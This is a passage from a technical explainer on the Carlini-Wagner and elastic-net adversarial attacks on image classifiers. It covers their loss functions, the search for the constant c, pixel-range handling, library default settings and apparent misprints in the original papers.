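The distance term keeps the image close to the original, the other term moves it towards the target label, and the constant $c$ sets the balance. Carlini and Wagner note that some value of $c$ gives the same solution as the constrained problem. Nobody knows that value in advance, so the attack searches for it.

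The 2013 attack of Szegedy and colleagues has the same general form, but it multiplies the distance term by the constant and uses the cross-entropy loss instead of $f$. This loss is minus the logarithm of the target's probability.

### The logit margin and kappa

The version of $f$ in the finished attack has one more part:

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\right)$$

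The inner maximum selects the non-target class with the largest logit, and this class may change during the attack. The logit margin compares the target only with that class, so it avoids JSMA-Z's weakness of giving weight to classes that have no chance of being predicted.

The outer maximum stops $f$ from falling below $-\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ stops decreasing once the target class is as probable as the most probable other class. Beyond that point only the distance term has a nonzero gradient, and it pulls the image back towards the original until the target becomes the less probable of the two. The image therefore settles almost exactly on the decision boundary, where the two classes are about equally probable.

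The attack continues until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by $\kappa$. After the softmax, the target is then $e^\kappa$ times as probable as the next most probable class, or about 148 times for $\kappa = 5$. A larger $\kappa$ requires a larger change to the image, but makes the result more likely to be misclassified by other networks too. Carlini and Wagner used $\kappa = 0$ in their main experiments.

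The same $\kappa$ can mean different things on different networks. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten leaves its labels unchanged, but a lead of 20 on the new scale is only 2 on the old one.

### Seven versions of f

Carlini and Wagner tested seven choices of $f$ on 1,000 random MNIST instances. For each they tried 20 values of $c$, with 10,000 steps of gradient descent at each value. In the table, $(e)^+$ means $\max(e, 0)$, and softplus, $\log(1+e^u)$, is a smooth version of it. The distances are averages over successful attempts only. All the figures come from runs with the change of variables that the finished attack uses to keep pixels in range.

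| | Function, as printed | Average case: success | Average case: distance | Worst case: success | Worst case: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $-\text{loss}_{F,t}(x') + 1$ | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 |
| $f_2$ | $(\max_{i \neq t} F(x')_i - F(x')_t)^+$ | 44% | 3.22 | 18% | 2.93 |
| $f_3$ | $\text{softplus}(\max_{i \neq t} F(x')_i - F(x')_t) - \log 2$ | 44% | 3.47 | 17% | 3.09 |
| $f_4$ | $(0.5 - F(x')_t)^+$ | 55% | 4.03 | 24% | 3.55 |
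| $f_5$ | $-\log(2F(x')_t - 2)$ | 100% | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 |
| $f_6$ | $(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t)^+$ | 100% | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 |
| $f_7$ | $\text{softplus}(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t) - \log 2$ | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 |

The logit gap $f_6$ produced the smallest changes of the functions that always succeeded, and the finished attack uses it with $\kappa$ added. Comparing $f_2$ with $f_6$ shows the effect of using logits, because the formulas differ only in that $f_2$ uses probabilities and $f_6$ uses logits.

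The mean distances for $f_2$ to $f_4$ look small only because they exclude failed attacks. In the worst case, the mean distance for $f_2$ falls as its success rate drops to 18%, because only the easiest images are left in the average.

In Carlini and Wagner's results, the cross-entropy loss, $f_1$, never failed, while $f_2$ to $f_4$ failed about half the time. It is therefore strange that they call $f_1$ the worst performer of the seven losses, although its changes were 25% larger than those of $f_6$ in the average case.

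The distances in this comparison are probably squared. CW-L2 has an average-case L2 distance of 1.76 in the main MNIST experiments, and 1.76 squared is 3.1, fairly close to the 3.47 in the table. If so, the cross-entropy loss produced changes that were only about 12% larger in unsquared L2 distance.

#### Two misprints

The formulas for $f_1$ and $f_5$ can't be right as printed. In $f_1$, the cross-entropy loss is small when the target is probable, so minimising the negative of the loss would drive the image away from the target. The sign of the loss should be reversed. In $f_5$, $F(x')_t$ is a probability and can't exceed 1, so $2F(x')_t - 2$ is never positive and has no real logarithm.

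It isn't clear what $f_5$ should have been. It was probably not the natural repair, $-\log(2F(x')_t)$, which is zero or less when the target has a probability of at least one half. That function differs from the repaired $f_1$ only by a constant, so the two would have the same gradient and should have given similar results, but the results differed (3.58 against 4.35). This doesn't affect $f_6$, and the attack doesn't depend on $f_1$ or $f_5$.

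### Why one value of c can't suit a probability

The problem with $f_2$ to $f_4$ is that their slopes change enormously during the attack, because the slope of a probability shrinks as the probability does. The target class's probability may start at one in a million, where $f_4$ is almost flat, but it is close to one half near the decision boundary, where the slope is large.

Carlini and Wagner checked this on the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target class's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The target class's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, flat at first and steep near the boundary.

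Moving away from the original image adds one unit of distance for every unit moved. Gradient descent will therefore only leave the starting point if $c$ times the slope of $f$ is greater than 1:

$$c > \frac{1}{|\nabla f(x)|}$$

The average slope was about $2^{-20}$ at the original image, so $c$ has to be about a million, and the average value the search found for $f_4$ was indeed $10^6$. By the time the image gets close to the boundary, the slope has risen to about $2^{-1}$. The push towards the target is now about half a million times stronger than the pull of the distance term, so the descent practically ignores distance. A smaller $c$ would fix that, but then the image would never have moved in the first place. (CW-L2 squares the distance, which removes the strict threshold at the starting point, but with too small a $c$ the image still settles very close to where it began.)

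The logit gap has roughly the same slope all the way, so one value of $c$ can work from start to finish.

Carlini and Wagner apply the same argument to the cross-entropy loss, but there it doesn't really work. Taking the logarithm of a probability cancels the factor that makes its slope so small:

$$\frac{\partial \log F_t}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_j F_j \frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

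At the start, when nearly all the probability is on the original label, descending the cross-entropy loss follows approximately the slope of the target's logit minus the slope of the original label's logit. The logit gap uses the same difference, which would explain why the cross-entropy loss always succeeded when the bare probabilities often failed. The weakness of the cross-entropy loss is that it never reaches a floor. The attack keeps changing the input to lower the loss after the label has changed, so a $c$ that is slightly too large produces a larger change than necessary.

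### Keeping pixels between 0 and 1

Most optimisers have no built-in way to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS-B, which has one. Carlini and Wagner wanted to be free to use others, so they compared three ways to enforce these limits.

**Projection** takes an ordinary step and then moves any pixel outside the range back to 0 or 1. Carlini and Wagner call this projected gradient descent, but it isn't the PGD attack, which also keeps the image within a set distance of the original. Many optimisers carry momentum from earlier steps, and projection interferes with this by changing the pixels without adjusting the momentum.

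**Clipping inside the function** lets the underlying values take any value but clips them before they enter $f$. If a pixel's underlying value is 1.3, the network receives 1. Lowering it to 1.2 doesn't change the network's input, so the slope is zero and the pixel can get stuck there even if 0.8 would be better.

**A change of variables** replaces each pixel with a new variable $w_i$ that can take any value:

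$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i) + 1)$$

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. CW-L2 uses this method, which makes the complete problem a search over $w$ with no constraints left:

$$\text{minimise } \left\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x\right\|_2^2 + c \cdot f\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\right)$$

A fully black or white pixel would need an infinite $w$, so the code stretches the range very slightly to avoid dividing by zero. A pixel of brightness $p$ changes at a rate of $2p(1-p)$ as $w$ changes, which is 0.5 for mid-grey but only 0.02 at a brightness of 0.01. Very dark and very bright pixels therefore change slowly at first, including most pixels in an MNIST image, which are black.

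With $f_6$, the average-case distances were 3.47 for the change of variables, 4.11 for clipping and 3.41 for projection. In the worst case they were 6.03, 7.50 and 5.89. Projection did slightly better than the change of variables, which Carlini and Wagner chose, and any harm it does to momentum isn't visible in these figures. The choice among these three methods mattered much less than whether the attack used logits or probabilities.

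### Finding c

A simple case shows how $c$ works. Suppose the logit gap starts at 3 and closes at a steady rate of 4 for each unit of L2 distance, so the boundary is 0.75 away. After moving a distance $s$ towards it, the image has a total penalty of

$$s^2 + c(3 - 4s)$$

This is smallest at $s = 2c$. With $c = 0.2$, the image stops at 0.4 and keeps its original label. It reaches the boundary at 0.75 only if $c$ is at least 0.375. Larger values of $c$ don't move it further, because $f$ is zero beyond the boundary.

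Making $c$ too large does no harm in this example, but it does on a real network, because the boundary is curved and gradient descent doesn't always find the lowest point. Carlini and Wagner explain that a large $c$ makes the first steps greedy. These steps move the image in whichever direction lowers $f$ fastest, regardless of distance, so it can end up at a part of the boundary that is further from the original than necessary.

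Carlini and Wagner tested $f_6$ on MNIST with values of $c$ from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when $c$ was below 0.1, and when $c$ was above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes to the image. These thresholds are specific to that network. Multiplying its logits by 100 would make $f$ 100 times larger and the right $c$ 100 times smaller.

The attack looks for the smallest $c$ that succeeds, using a modified binary search that roughly tries a smaller value after a success and a larger one after a failure. The distance this $c$ gives is usually close to the best that any $c$ achieves, though not always equal to it. In 70% of cases it was within 5% of the best, and in 98% it was within 30%.

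### Descent, restarts and rounding

At each value of $c$, the attack minimises the penalty with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size of each variable according to its recent gradients. Carlini and Wagner also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum, which produced equally good adversarial examples but took much longer. In 92% of cases, Adam came within 5% of its final result after 1,000 of the 10,000 steps they allowed.

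Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum and miss a better solution elsewhere. To reduce this risk, the attack can run gradient descent for a fixed number of steps from each of several random points near the original image. It draws these points from a ball around the image whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. More restarts make a poor result less likely but can't rule it out.

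The last step is rounding. The optimiser treats brightness as continuous, but an 8-bit image has only 256 levels, so a change of 0.001, about a quarter of a level, disappears when the image is saved. Rounding rarely mattered for earlier attacks, such as a gradient-sign attack that moves every pixel by 0.1, or about 25 levels. CW's changes are much smaller, and with $\kappa = 0$ the image sits right at the boundary, where rounding can return it to the original label.

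If an image no longer fools the classifier after rounding, the attack uses a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time among the allowed levels until it does. Carlini and Wagner report that this search never failed. They measured all their success rates after rounding, which makes them more believable than rates for images that can't be stored in an ordinary file.

### CW-L0: removing pixels one at a time

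Gradient descent can't minimise L0 directly. L0 counts the changed pixels, and each adds one however large its change. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't indicate which pixels to restore.

CW-L0 gets around this by using CW-L2 to find out which pixels the attack can do without:

1. Allow every pixel to change.
2. Run CW-L2 on the allowed pixels, starting with a very small $c$ such as $10^{-4}$. If it fails, double $c$ and try again, up to a limit such as $10^{10}$.
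3. Estimate how much each pixel's change helped to lower $f$.
4. Return the pixel that helped least to its original value and freeze it there.
5. Repeat from step 2 until CW-L2 can no longer find an adversarial example, then keep the last one it found.

The estimate in step 3 multiplies the slope of $f$ with respect to the pixel, $g_i$, by the pixel's change, $\delta_i$. A pixel with a slope of −2 that moved by 0.3 lowered $f$ by about 0.6. A pixel with a slope of −0.1 that moved by 0.5 lowered it by only about 0.05, so the attack would freeze the second pixel, even though it changed more. Carlini and Wagner also tried freezing the pixel that had changed the least, but the final images had 1.5 times as many altered pixels.

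Implementing the rule as printed in the paper would freeze the wrong pixel. The rule picks the pixel with the lowest $g_i \delta_i$, but this product is negative when a change lowers $f$, so the lowest value belongs to the most useful pixel. The paper's explanation makes clear that the pixel to freeze is the one whose change reduces $f$ least.

CW-L0 starts each round of CW-L2 from the previous round's solution instead of the original image. Freezing one more pixel usually changes the solution only slightly, so each round needs few steps. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this makes CW-L0 about as fast as CW-L2 with a single starting point, but CW-L0 is much slower on ImageNet.

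CW-L0 is greedy like JSMA, but it shrinks the set of pixels it can change instead of growing it. It never unfreezes a pixel. The final set is minimal in the sense that the attack fails when it freezes the next pixel, but a completely different set might be smaller. Its advantage over JSMA is that it uses CW-L2 to readjust all the remaining pixels after every removal.

### CW-L-infinity: a falling ceiling

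The L-infinity distance has a gradient, but only for one feature at a time. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The distance is 0.50, the larger change, so its gradient penalises only that pixel, and the optimiser can raise the other change from 0.49 to 0.51. The penalty then moves to the second pixel, and the first can grow again. Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent oscillated in this way and made almost no progress.

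They replaced the distance with a penalty on every change larger than a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{minimise } c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i (|\delta_i| - \tau)^+$$

In the example above, a threshold of 0.45 would penalise the changes to both pixels at once and shrink both. (The paper's formula omits the absolute value around $\delta_i$, which would leave darkened pixels unpenalised.) Changes below the threshold are not penalised, so the attack can change every pixel by up to that amount.

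The threshold $\tau$ starts at 1, where it has no effect because no pixel can change by more than 1. If the attack finds a solution with every change below $\tau$, it multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and runs again from that solution. Otherwise it stops. Getting $\tau$ below 0.1 takes 22 reductions. As in CW-L0, $c$ starts very low and doubles after each failure. With the warm start, the procedure takes about as long as CW-L2 from a single starting point.

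### Settings, and how to make the attack fail

A user of CW-L2 has to choose five numbers, and bad choices can make a weak network look robust. Carlini, in *l2 attack*, the code for CW-L2, gives default values for all of them. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* module, part of a maintained library, has its own version of the attack with some very different defaults:

| Setting | Original code | Library |
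|---|---|---|
| $\kappa$, the lead required | 0 | 0 |
| First value of $c$ | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Search steps over $c$ | 9 | 10 |
| Iterations per search step | 10,000 | 10 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Type of attack | targeted | untargeted |

The biggest difference is the number of **iterations**. The original code takes up to 90,000 steps per image, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox takes up to 100. These counts aren't directly comparable, because the Toolbox uses a line search that tries several lengths for each step, with up to five halvings and five doublings. Even so, a failure after ten iterations is poor evidence that a network is robust. The Toolbox describes CW-L2 as one of the most effective attacks and recommends it for evaluating defences, which is hard to reconcile with that default. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner*, from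 another library, uses 5 search steps of 1,000 iterations each, which is much closer to the original.

**The learning rate** controls the size of each step, so it limits how far the attack can move in a given number of iterations. Suppose the change of variables places a black pixel at 0.0000005 instead of exactly 0. The pixel then starts at $w = -7.25$ and must move to $w = -1.10$ to reach a brightness of 0.1. Adam moves each variable by roughly the learning rate per step, so at 0.01 this takes around 600 steps. An Adam version of the attack with ten iterations would barely change the background of an MNIST image. A lower rate requires more iterations, while a higher rate needs fewer but, according to a comment in the original code, gives less accurate results.

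**The first value of $c$** hardly matters when **the number of search steps** is large, because the search will correct it. With only a few steps, the search can run out before it reaches a $c$ that works if the first value is far too low, and the attack then reports a failure. If the first value is far too high, the attack succeeds but makes an unnecessarily large change. These problems are a particular risk on a network whose logits are on an unusual scale.

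**Kappa** should stay at 0 when the aim is to measure the smallest change that fools the network. If it is high, the attack may reject an image that already gets the target label because the target's lead over the other classes is too small. The success rate then measures how often the attack reached the required confidence, and the network may be much easier to fool than the rate suggests.

The type of attack matters when comparing results. In an untargeted attack, the roles in $f$ swap round. With $s$ as the original label, it becomes

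$$f(x') = \max\left(Z(x')_s - \max_{i \neq s} Z(x')_i,\ -\kappa\right)$$

and any other label will do. Someone who runs the library with its default will get distances that look smaller than the paper's average case, simply because the task is easier.

Carlini and Wagner ask users of *nn robust attacks*, their code for all three attacks, to supply a network without its softmax. If a user leaves the softmax on, no parameter can fix the mistake. The attack treats probabilities as logits, which turns $f_6$ into $f_2$, a function that failed in more than half of average-case attempts. Any $\kappa$ of 1 or more is also unreachable, because one probability can't exceed another by more than 1.

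The library's versions of the other two attacks also allow only ten iterations by default. Its CW-L-infinity multiplies the threshold by 0.9, as in the paper. A factor closer to 1 would give a more accurate result but take more rounds. The attack starts $c$ at 0.00001, doubles it after failures and stops at 20. The library's CW-L0 accepts a mask that restricts from the start which features may change, which would help when some features must stay fixed.

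Differences like these are one reason to be wary of a result labelled only "CW". When Cinà and colleagues compared more than 100 attack implementations, they found faults that kept many from reaching better solutions and some from running at all. They also limited the number of forward and backward passes that each attack could make through the network. This puts CW at a disadvantage because it runs a full descent for every value of $c$ and discards most of the results. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which reports on the same benchmark, lists σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD, but not CW, as the four consistently strongest attacks.

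## The elastic-net attack

EAD modifies CW-L2 by adding an L1 penalty to the objective and replacing the tanh substitution and Adam with an optimiser that can return a pixel to exactly its original value. Chen and colleagues designed it because the leading attacks of the time minimised L2 or L-infinity, and few people had studied L1.

### The objective

EAD looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

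$$\text{minimise } c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The logit margin $f$, its weight $c$ and the confidence $\kappa$ inside $f$ are the same as in CW-L2. The elastic-net attack adds an L1 distance term with weight $\beta$.

The attack takes its name from elastic-net regularisation, a statistical method for fitting regressions with very many features. It penalises the coefficients with a mixture of L1 and squared L2 terms. The lasso uses only the L1 term, and ridge regression uses only the squared L2 term. The lasso tends to pick one feature from a group of closely correlated ones and drop the rest, while the elastic net can keep the whole group.

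Similarly, in an image, the squared L2 term makes the attack split a change between two pixels that have the same influence on the label, because splitting it lowers the L2 penalty. With the L1 term alone, changing one pixel or both would be equally good.

### Why an L1 penalty gives exact zeros

If $c \cdot f$ falls by $p$ for each unit of increase in a feature, then changing that feature alone by $\delta$ adds $\delta^2 - p\delta$ to the CW-L2 objective. This is smallest at $\delta = p/2$, so CW-L2 slightly changes even features with a weak influence.

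With the L1 penalty, the attack minimises $\delta^2 - p\delta + \beta|\delta|$. For a positive $p$, the answer is now

$$\delta = \begin{cases} (p-\beta)/2 & \text{if } p > \beta \\ 0 & \text{if } p \leq \beta \end{cases}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the two penalties compare like this:

| Influence $p$ | Change with L2 only | Change with L1 and L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.04 | 0 |
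| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The difference comes from how the two penalties behave near zero. The slope of $\delta^2$ is $2\delta$, so the squared penalty barely penalizes a tiny change. The L1 penalty has a slope of $\beta$ at any size of change, so a feature with less influence than $\beta$ stays unchanged. The L1 penalty also reduces each of the larger changes in the table by 0.05, so the features that still change have to change more to reach the target label.

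### The algorithm

The L1 penalty has a corner at zero, where its slope jumps from $-\beta$ to $\beta$. EAD therefore keeps this penalty out of the gradient and deals with it in a separate step. Write $h(x') = c \cdot f(x') + \|x'-x\|_2^2$ for the rest of the objective, which is simply the objective of CW-L2. For one value of $c$, the attack begins at the original image, $x^{(0)} = v^{(0)} = x$, and repeats four steps:

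1. Take a gradient step on $h$: $z = v^{(k)} - \alpha_k \nabla h(v^{(k)})$.
2. Shrink and threshold the result: $x^{(k+1)} = S_\beta(z)$.
3. Add momentum: $v^{(k+1)} = x^{(k+1)} + \frac{k}{k+3}\left(x^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}\right)$.
4. If the network gives $x^{(k+1)}$ the target label, keep it as a candidate.

The function $S_\beta$ in step 2 treats each pixel separately and has three branches:

$$S_\beta(z)_i = \begin{cases} \min(z_i - \beta,\ 1) & \text{if } z_i - x_i > \beta \\ x_i & \text{if } |z_i - x_i| \leq \beta \\ \max(z_i + \beta,\ 0) & \text{if } z_i - x_i < -\beta \end{cases}$$

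A pixel more than $\beta$ brighter than the original loses $\beta$, and one more than $\beta$ darker gains $\beta$. A pixel within $\beta$ of its original value returns to that value. The minimum and maximum clip the result to the allowed range, so the attack doesn't need tanh. Each branch needs only one limit because a brightened pixel stays above its original value after shrinking, so it can't fall below 0.

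Steps 1 and 2 alone are ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. Adding the momentum in step 3 makes it FISTA, the "fast" version that Beck and Teboulle published in 2009. FISTA takes the next gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current image, in the direction the image has been moving. The factor $k/(k+3)$ starts at 0, reaches one half at $k = 3$ and approaches 1 as $k$ grows. The course notes *Large-Scale and Composite Optimization* explain that looking ahead lets the method accumulate information about the function's curvature over many steps.

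According to the notes *FISTA (Fast ISTA)*, the remaining error after $k$ iterations falls in proportion to $1/k^2$ with FISTA, instead of $1/k$ with ISTA. That guarantee holds for convex functions, whose local minima are all global. A neural network's logit margin isn't convex, so FISTA is a sensible choice here but isn't guaranteed to find the best solution.

Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 iterations for each of nine values of $c$, starting at 0.001 and choosing the rest with the same search as CW-L2. The step size $\alpha_k$ started at 0.01 and followed a square-root decay. IBM's *EAD Attack*, the code released with the paper, suggests saving time by fixing $c$ at a large value and skipping the search. This is fine for testing whether an attack can succeed at all but poor for measuring distances, because a large $c$ inflates them.

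#### Choosing among the candidates

A run can produce hundreds of successful images, and EAD has two rules for picking one. The EN rule picks the image with the least elastic-net distortion, $\beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2$, and the L1 rule picks the one with the least L1 distortion. The choice of rule doesn't affect the search, so both rules could be applied to the same run.

Suppose candidate A has an L1 distance of 17.4 and an L2 distance of 2.0, while B has 14.1 and 2.2. With $\beta = 0.001$, the EN scores are 4.017 for A and 4.854 for B, so the EN rule selects A, while the L1 rule selects B. The L1 distances contribute less than 0.02 to either score, so at this $\beta$ the EN rule is nearly a least-L2 rule. It would select B only if $\beta$ were above about 0.25.

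### One pixel in numbers

Suppose a pixel's original brightness is 0.300, $\beta = 0.001$ and the step size is 0.01. At $k = 6$, the pixel's brightness is 0.345 in the image $x^{(6)}$ and 0.350 in the momentum point $v^{(6)}$.

Let the slope of $c \cdot f$ for this pixel be −1.5. The squared L2 term has a slope of $2 \times 0.05 = 0.1$, making −1.4 in total. The gradient step moves the pixel up by $0.01 \times 1.4 = 0.014$, to 0.364. This is 0.064 above the original, which is more than $\beta$, so the first branch applies and the pixel becomes 0.363. The momentum factor is $6/9$, and the next gradient will use

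$$0.363 + \tfrac{6}{9}(0.363 - 0.345) = 0.375$$

Now suppose the same pixel is still at 0.300, with no momentum, and the slope of $c \cdot f$ is only −0.05. The gradient step moves it to 0.3005. This change is smaller than $\beta$, so the middle branch resets the pixel to 0.300. This repeats at every iteration until the slope exceeds 0.1 in magnitude, which is when a step size of 0.01 moves the pixel by more than 0.001.

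A darkened pixel goes through the third branch, so if the gradient step leaves it at 0.290, shrinking brings it back up to 0.291. Clipping only matters near the ends of the range. For example, a bright pixel that reaches 1.010 after the gradient step shrinks to 1.009, and the attack then clips it to 1. The momentum point may lie slightly outside the range, but the attack never treats it as a candidate.

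### What beta does

Chen and colleagues tried eight values of $\beta$ from 0.00001 to 0.05 with each rule, using 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset. These are some of the average-case distances on MNIST, where every attack succeeded:

| $\beta$ | EN rule: L1 | L2 | L-infinity | L1 rule: L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 22.60 | 1.980 | 0.515 | 21.75 | 1.965 | 0.525 |
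| 0.0001 | 20.98 | 1.951 | 0.521 | 18.69 | 1.983 | 0.565 |
| 0.001 | 17.40 | 2.001 | 0.594 | 14.11 | 2.211 | 0.768 |
| 0.01 | 13.56 | 2.395 | 0.852 | 11.69 | 2.680 | 0.970 |
| 0.05 | 13.38 | 2.712 | 0.919 | 11.59 | 2.873 | 0.993 |

A larger $\beta$ reduces the L1 distance and, over most of the range, increases the other two. The attack leaves more pixels unchanged, so it must change the remaining ones more. In the last row of the table, the most altered pixel changes by almost the full range from black to white, much as in JSMA.

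The paper doesn't report how many pixels change, but the L1 and L2 distances give a rough estimate. If $m$ pixels all change by the same amount, then $m = (L_1/L_2)^2$. Without the L1 penalty, EAD's average distances on MNIST correspond to about 134 equally altered pixels. With the L1 rule, the figure falls to 41 at $\beta = 0.001$ and 16 at $\beta = 0.05$. The true counts must be higher because real changes vary in size, but the changes clearly become much more concentrated.

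On CIFAR-10, the L1 distance stops falling sooner:

| $\beta$ | EN rule: L1 | L2 | L-infinity | L1 rule: L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 12.24 | 0.391 | 0.047 | 11.03 | 0.400 | 0.052 |
| 0.0001 | 10.40 | 0.414 | 0.058 | 7.70 | 0.472 | 0.089 |
| 0.001 | 8.18 | 0.502 | 0.097 | 6.13 | 0.617 | 0.171 |
| 0.005 | 8.46 | 0.619 | 0.145 | 5.15 | 0.894 | 0.372 |
| 0.01 | 8.11 | 0.741 | 0.209 | 5.28 | 0.958 | 0.417 |
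| 0.05 | 7.74 | 1.075 | 0.426 | 6.57 | 1.234 | 0.573 |

With the L1 rule, the best value of $\beta$ is 0.005. Raising it to 0.05 makes the image worse by all three measures, including the L1 distance that the penalty is supposed to reduce. The effect is largest for hard targets, with the worst-case L1 distance rising from 7.98 to 12.81. It is milder on MNIST, where raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.05 increases the worst-case distance from 17.29 to 18.67 but barely changes the average.

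Chen and colleagues blame excessive shrinking and thresholding. At $\beta = 0.05$, every iteration pulls each altered pixel back toward its original value by about 13 of the 256 brightness levels, and at the first step size an untouched pixel can't move unless its slope exceeds 5. The search must then raise $c$ until a few pixels move. These are probably the pixels with the steepest slopes at the start, which may not be the best set for reaching the target.

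#### The choice of 0.001

Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 for their other experiments because this value cuts the L1 distance substantially on both datasets while leaving L2 and L-infinity comparable to their values at $\beta = 0$.

That description fits MNIST with the EN rule fairly well. Compared with $\beta = 0$, L1 falls by 23%, while L2 rises by 2% and L-infinity by 16%. It fits CIFAR-10 poorly, because L1 falls by 39% but L2 rises by 28% and L-infinity more than doubles, from 0.045 to 0.097. With the L1 rule, L-infinity on CIFAR-10 is almost four times as large as at $\beta = 0$. A $\beta$ of 0.001 is a reasonable default, but someone who mainly cares about L1 could do better with a larger value, at least on these two networks.

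### Beta at zero and CW-L2

When $\beta = 0$, EAD's L1 term disappears and its objective is the same as CW-L2's, but its algorithm is still different. CW-L2 is therefore a special case of EAD only in its objective, though Chen and colleagues call it the $\beta = 0$ case of EAD and IBM repeats this in the description of the code.

With $\beta = 0$, the shrink-and-threshold step only clips pixels to the allowed range, so EAD becomes projected gradient descent with momentum and a decaying step size. CW-L2 minimises the same objective using a tanh change of variables and Adam. Because the objective has many local minima, the two optimisers can easily reach different solutions, so running EAD code with $\beta = 0$ doesn't exactly reproduce a CW-L2 result.

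The paper has results for both, which show how large the difference is:

| | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, average case: EAD at $\beta = 0$ | 22.63 | 1.953 | 0.512 |
| MNIST, average case: CW-L2 | 22.46 | 1.972 | 0.514 |
| MNIST, worst case: EAD at $\beta = 0$ | 31.43 | 2.510 | 0.644 |
| MNIST, worst case: CW-L2 | 32.30 | 2.639 | 0.663 |
| CIFAR-10, best case: EAD at $\beta = 0$ | 6.643 | 0.201 | 0.023 |
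| CIFAR-10, best case: CW-L2 | 7.167 | 0.209 | 0.022 |

EAD's optimiser, FISTA, and Adam with tanh give practically identical results in the average case. In the worst case on MNIST, FISTA finds changes that are 5% smaller by L2, though it succeeds in 99.8% of attempts, compared with 99.9% for Adam with tanh. So FISTA is at least as good here, and it may be slightly better on the hard targets.

EAD and CW-L2 differ in both penalty and optimiser, so either could explain a difference in their results. On MNIST, changing only the optimiser does not change the average L1 distance. The reduction to 17.40 at $\beta = 0.001$ must therefore come from the shrink-and-threshold step.

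### The missing step size

The printed algorithm shrinks each pixel by $\beta$, but the standard ISTA step shrinks it by the step size times $\beta$, so $\beta$ means something different in the two. With a $\beta$ of 0.001 and a step size of 0.01, the standard step would shrink each pixel by 0.00001, a hundred times less.

To see the effect, consider a brightened pixel that has stopped moving. The gradient step pushes it up by $\alpha$ times the downward slope of $h$, and shrinking pulls it back by the same amount. With the standard step, the balance is

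$$\alpha \times \text{slope} = \alpha\beta, \quad \text{so} \quad \text{slope} = \beta$$

which is what the objective requires at its minimum. With the printed step it is

$$\alpha \times \text{slope} = \beta, \quad \text{so} \quad \text{slope} = \beta/\alpha$$

The attack therefore behaves as if the L1 penalty had a weight of $\beta/\alpha$, which starts at 0.1 with the default settings. The paper's proof that its step solves the objective omits the step size from the shrinking operation, which is correct only if the step size is 1.

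The effective weight also grows during a run, because the step size decays while $\beta$ stays fixed. After 1,000 iterations with square-root decay, the step size is about 0.0003 and the effective weight is about 3.2. A single run therefore covers a range of L1 weights and produces varied candidates, which is probably one reason the two selection rules give such different results at the same $\beta$.

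#### Did the original experiments use the printed step?

The published distances strongly suggest that they did. On MNIST, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.01 lowered the average L1 distance by 9.07 and raised the average L2 distance from 1.953 to 2.395, which increases its square by about 1.9. If the L1 weight were 0.01, the attack would have lowered the L1 penalty by only 0.09 while raising the squared L2 penalty by 1.9, and the images it found at $\beta = 0$ would have been better solutions. With a weight of 1, which is $\beta/\alpha$ at the start of the run, the L1 penalty falls by 9.07, more than offsetting the 1.9 increase. Squaring the average L2 distance only approximates the average squared distance, but that can't account for a twentyfold mismatch.

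Library code follows the printed formula too. Torchattacks, a collection of attacks for the PyTorch framework, takes its gradient step on the CW loss plus squared L2, multiplies that gradient by the step size, and then shrinks by plain $\beta$. Araujo (2019), in *advertorch / attacks / ead.py*, part of another PyTorch library, does the same. Both reduce the step size from 0.01 towards zero, but their other defaults differ, and so do the resulting L1 weights:

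| Setting | Chen and colleagues | Torchattacks | Araujo |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Iterations for each $c$ | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Selection rule | EN and L1 | EN | EN, with L1 as an option |
| Effective L1 weight at the first iteration | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Effective L1 weight at the last iteration | 3.2 | 1 | 100 |

The attack can still work with an extreme weight of 100 because successful images from earlier in the run still count. Torchattacks also carries the altered image over from one value of $c$ to the next, while Araujo's version returns to the original each time. Results reported as "EAD" with these libraries' default settings therefore come from noticeably different attacks.

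EAD's adversarial examples are still valid, since the network mislabels them and their measured distances are correct. But the meaning of a given $\beta$ depends on the step size. *Adversarial Survey* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), the code for a comparison of 18 ImageNet classifiers, includes an example command that runs EAD with a step size of 0.001. Under the printed formula, any given $\beta$ would start with ten times as much weight at that step size as at 0.01. The number of iterations also matters, because it changes how far the step size decays. Anyone who wants the objective as written should multiply the shrinkage by the current step size and choose a larger $\beta$ to compensate.

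### Why not keep tanh and Adam?

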